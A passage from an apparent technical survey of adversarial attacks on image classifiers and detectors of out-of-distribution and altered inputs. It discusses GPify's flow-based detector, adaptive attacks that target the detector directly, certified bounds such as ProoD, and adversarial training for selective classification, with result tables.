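Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues reused the four classifiers and flows from their selective classification test and attacked all 1,000 ID test images. They saved a copy of each image as soon as the classifier misclassified it, and further copies when the classifier's confidence in the wrong class passed 90%, 95% and 99%. The table gives GPify's AUROC for separating clean images from altered ones.

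| Saved when | ResNet34 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT-B16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first misclassified | 96.04% | 95.79% | 89.45% | 79.01% |
| confidence above 90% | 97.75% | 23.59% | 79.64% | 80.26% |
| confidence above 95% | 97.81% | 13.65% | 74.84% | 83.61% |
| confidence above 99% | 98.81% | 1.89% | 80.43% | 92.63% |

An AUROC of 1.89% means GPify scored nearly every altered image as safer than nearly every clean one, so the flow must have treated the altered features as ordinary.

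Ordinary features alone would not make the AUROC that low. If the percentiles of both groups were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and clean images had an MSP of 0.8, the clean image would still score higher in about 40% of the pairs. Either the flow rated the altered images as more typical than the clean ones, or its percentiles hardly varied. The second explanation is consistent with GPify nearly matching the MSP in selective classification on EfficientNet-B0. GPify's score would then depend almost entirely on the MSP, which the attack was designed to raise.

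This would also explain the good result in the first row. When an image has only just crossed a decision boundary, two classes have almost the same probability, so the MSP is at most about 0.5. The MSP alone would rank such an image below most clean ones, so it could probably detect the altered images in the first row, although Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues argue that it cannot. They don't report how the MSP or the flow does by itself in this test, so the density may have contributed nothing to the 95.79%.

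The rows above 90% are better evidence. On Swin-B, the AUROC rises from 80% to 93% as the attack's confidence increases, and this rise cannot be due to the MSP. ResNet34 does even better, but its selective classification results included a jump that may come from tied scores, and ties could affect this test too. On ViT-B16, the AUROC stays between 75% and 80%, so any threshold that accepts most clean images would also accept many altered ones.

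Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues call the experiment minor and say that it cannot show how GPify compares with dedicated detectors of adversarial inputs. They also note that the results differ between architectures, especially for EfficientNet, and ask for further study. They conclude that GPify "does have the capability" to detect adversarial inputs, which is fair for Swin-B and probably for ResNet34, but not for the method in general.

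EfficientNet is not the only model with this problem. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) also assumes that attacked images should land in low-density regions of feature space, and scores images by their Mahalanobis distance in the features of deepfake detectors. On one detector, the AUROC for separating attacked images from all others was 51.5%, barely better than guessing. When the comparison was with real photographs that had only been JPEG-compressed, the AUROC was close to zero, because the compressed photographs lay farther from the centre of the "real" class than the attacked images did. A threshold on that distance would therefore reject the harmless compressed photographs before the attacked images.

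### When the attacker knows about the detector

GPify's test used an attack aimed only at the classifier. Someone who knows that a detector is running can aim at both. *USAD* (2026), a study of a statistical detector, sets up its test this way. Its attacker has full access to the classifier and the detector, and searches within a fixed pixel limit for the images that maximize

classifier's loss − detection statistic

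An attacker could target GPify by maximizing the probability of a wrong class plus some multiple of the flow's log-likelihood. Both terms can be differentiated with respect to the pixels, so the attack needs no new technique.

An attack that simply followed the gradient of the GPify score would make GPify look robust even if it isn't. The likelihood percentile is a count, so it changes in steps, and its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to move in. A competent attacker would instead use the log-likelihood, which puts images in the same order and has a usable gradient. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector that also converts scores to ranks, and substitutes a smooth approximation for that step when computing gradients. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, its robust accuracy under this attack, without other defences, was only 21% to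 23%.

An attacker could even ignore the flow and alter a photograph of a spitz until its feature vector matches that of a genuine photograph of a fox. GPify would then have to score the two images alike. Whether a small alteration is enough depends on how sensitive the classifier's features are to changes in the pixels.

Reviewing earlier work, Kalita and Singh note that detectors which look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. Two examples from OOD detection are ATOM and ACET, which train a classifier on OOD images altered to raise its confidence. A 2021 paper reported near-perfect detection of such images when pixel values could change by up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues attacked the published models with a wider range of methods and a pixel limit only about a third as large. ATOM's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers fell from 99.6% to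 8.6%. ACET's held up on CIFAR-10 but fell from 90.2% to 0.0% on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues explain that this kind of training makes the confidence nearly flat around OOD images, so gradients vanish and a simple attack can miss alterations that work.

Recent tests of density-based detectors are few, and they don't settle how GPify would do.

- Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, makes large, visible changes that leave the classifier's right answer in place but make the picture hard for people to recognize. The MSP and the energy score caught none of these images, and a Mahalanobis detector caught all of them. When the attack took the Mahalanobis detector into account, it evaded detection without becoming less successful. GPify's test used a different kind of alteration, so this result carries over only loosely.
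- *FlowPure* (2025) uses a continuous normalizing flow to turn attacked images back into clean ones. It reports near-perfect detection too, but against attacks that were unaware of the detector.

Evading a detector can also make an attack change fewer predictions. Kalita and Singh built a detector that checks whether a prediction survives small changes such as blur, then attacked it with full knowledge of the detector. With pixel changes limited to 4/255, an attack that ignored the detector changed 98% of predictions, and the detector's AUROC was 81%. When the attack put a heavy weight on evasion, the AUROC fell to 9%, but only 6% of predictions changed. A moderate weight worked better for the attacker, changing 70% of predictions with an AUROC of 67%. This detector measures stability, not density, and Kalita and Singh did not run an informed attack on the Mahalanobis score. Nobody seems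 to have measured the trade-off for GPify.

### Altered ID images and altered OOD images

An attacker can alter an image of a spitz so that the classifier labels it a fox, as in GPify's test, or alter an image of a penguin so that the classifier confidently labels it a spitz. A detector should still reject the altered penguin image, because it still shows a penguin. It is less clear that a detector should reject the altered spitz image, because a better classifier would recognize the dog. Meinke and colleagues add that some small alterations, such as ordinary camera noise, leave an image in-distribution, while others make it so atypical that it should arguably count as OOD.

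The available guarantees cover only altered OOD images. They set an upper limit on the confidence that any alteration of a given size can produce, which is stronger than showing that a particular attack failed.

#### A bound from Gaussian mixtures

Meinke and Hein apply the mixture formula to their Gaussian mixtures, so confidence depends on the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. A Gaussian falls steadily with distance from its centre, so it is easy to bound over a whole neighbourhood. If an image can move by at most R, the ID density is highest if it moves R closer to every ID centre, and the OOD density is lowest if it moves R away from every OOD centre. No single move need achieve all this, but the true ratio can never be worse. With b as this worst-case ratio, C classes and λ OOD inputs per ID input, the confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most

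(1/C) · (1 + C·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

Suppose there are ten classes and λ is 1. The ID and OOD data both follow normal distributions with mean 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 10 respectively. An input at 4 that can move by 1 might reach 3, where the ID density is 0.0044, or 5, where the OOD density is 0.035. That gives b = 0.126 and a maximum confidence of 0.20, whatever the softmax probabilities are. If the input can move by 2, the bound rises to 0.66, because the neighbourhood now extends well into the ID data.

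The same calculation doesn't work for a flow, because its coupling layers contain arbitrary networks and distance from the data therefore gives no simple limit on the density. Gaussians allow the calculation but model the density less well. Meinke and colleagues later wrote that Gaussian mixtures are not powerful enough to give guarantees for OOD images close to complex ID data.

Meinke and Hein tested the bound on 200 images of random noise, which should be easy for any detector. Around each image, they took the largest neighbourhood in which their method guarantees a confidence of at most 1.1/C, and checked that it contained no training or test images. For each method, they then searched the neighbourhood for the image with the highest ID confidence. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

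| Method | Plain noise | Worst image found nearby |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Meinke and Hein | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give low confidence on a large collection of OOD images, without altering the images first. The comparison favours Meinke and Hein's method, since they chose neighbourhoods in which it could not fail. The drop from perfect separation to none is still striking for the Mahalanobis distance, the method in the table most similar to a flow density.

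#### ProoD: bounding a detector instead of a density

In ProoD, a method by Meinke and colleagues, a small network estimates p(in | x). They certify this network with interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on every value in the network. If one unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Repeating this for every layer gives an upper bound on p(in | x) that holds for all permitted alterations of the input.

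When p(in | x) is low, the mixture formula limits the final confidence even if the attacker drives the maximum softmax probability to 1. For example, with ten classes and p(in | x) at most 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28.

An upper bound on GPify's percentile would limit its score in the same way, but a useful bound would be much harder to get because interval bounds become loose in deep networks. ProoD's detector has only five layers with weights, while GPify's percentile depends on the whole feature extractor followed by ten coupling layers.

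The next table gives AUROCs for OOD images before and after an attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guaranteed AUROC holds against every attack within that limit.

| ID data | OOD data | Outlier exposure, unaltered | Outlier exposure, attacked | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | house numbers | 97.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
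| CIFAR-100 | house numbers | 92.3% | 0.0% | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Animals | flowers | 96.9% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
| Animals | aircraft | 99.7% | 0.4% | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

ProoD is almost as accurate as a plain network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, at 94.99% against 95.01%. Its guaranteed figures are close to what the best attack achieved, so proving tighter bounds would add little. But the guarantees are modest, and they don't help at thresholds used in practice. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD accepts 9.1% of unaltered house-number images and essentially all of the attacked ones. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they tested, including theirs, gives a useful guarantee on this measure while keeping its ordinary performance.

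ProoD's detector can also be added to a classifier that is already trained. This gave guaranteed AUROCs of 50% to 60% for distinguishing the animal photographs from flowers, aircraft and cars, compared with 58% to 67% when the classifier was trained with the detector in place.

Neither guarantee covers the altered spitz image. To protect against such attacks, Meinke and colleagues suggest pairing ProoD with a classifier trained to resist them. They tested this with a network that correctly classified 58.5% of attacked CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Adding ProoD left the network's predictions unchanged and improved OOD detection in all but one comparison.

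### Selective classification under attack

The usual defence against altered ID images is adversarial training, which attacks the network during training so that it learns to answer correctly anyway. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tests whether networks trained this way can also identify which of their answers to reject. It compares six existing methods with a new one, EV-AT, using AutoAttack, a strong, standard collection of attacks.

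The main measure is AUGRC, which is the share of all inputs that are accepted but misclassified, averaged over coverage levels. Lower is better. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaged over clean and attacked images. AWP, IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP are refinements of adversarial training.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05% | 7.85 |
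| The same with AWP | 68.07% | 8.02 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90% | 8.00 |
| TRADES-AWP | 70.29% | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84% | 6.52 |

IKL-AT is almost two points more accurate than standard adversarial training but has a worse AUGRC, because it is worse at ranking its mistakes below its correct answers. Under attack, TRADES-AWP could accept only 26% of images at a risk of 5%, and IKL-AT 23%.

Like a Posterior Network, EV-AT outputs a count of evidence for each class, but a neural network produces the counts directly, without a density. During training, an attack searches for the altered image whose log counts differ most from those of the original, and the loss penalizes that difference. If no log count changes by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of exp(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. Stable counts therefore keep both the prediction and the confidence stable. Without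 this penalty, average accuracy in one set of experiments fell from 71.5% to 20.1%.

These results probably overstate the robustness of all seven methods, because AutoAttack searches for any misclassification, not specifically one that would pass the rejection threshold. An attacker could target confident errors, as the attack on GPify did. Even under AutoAttack, EV-AT misclassified about 44% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images, which leaves many errors for rejection to catch.
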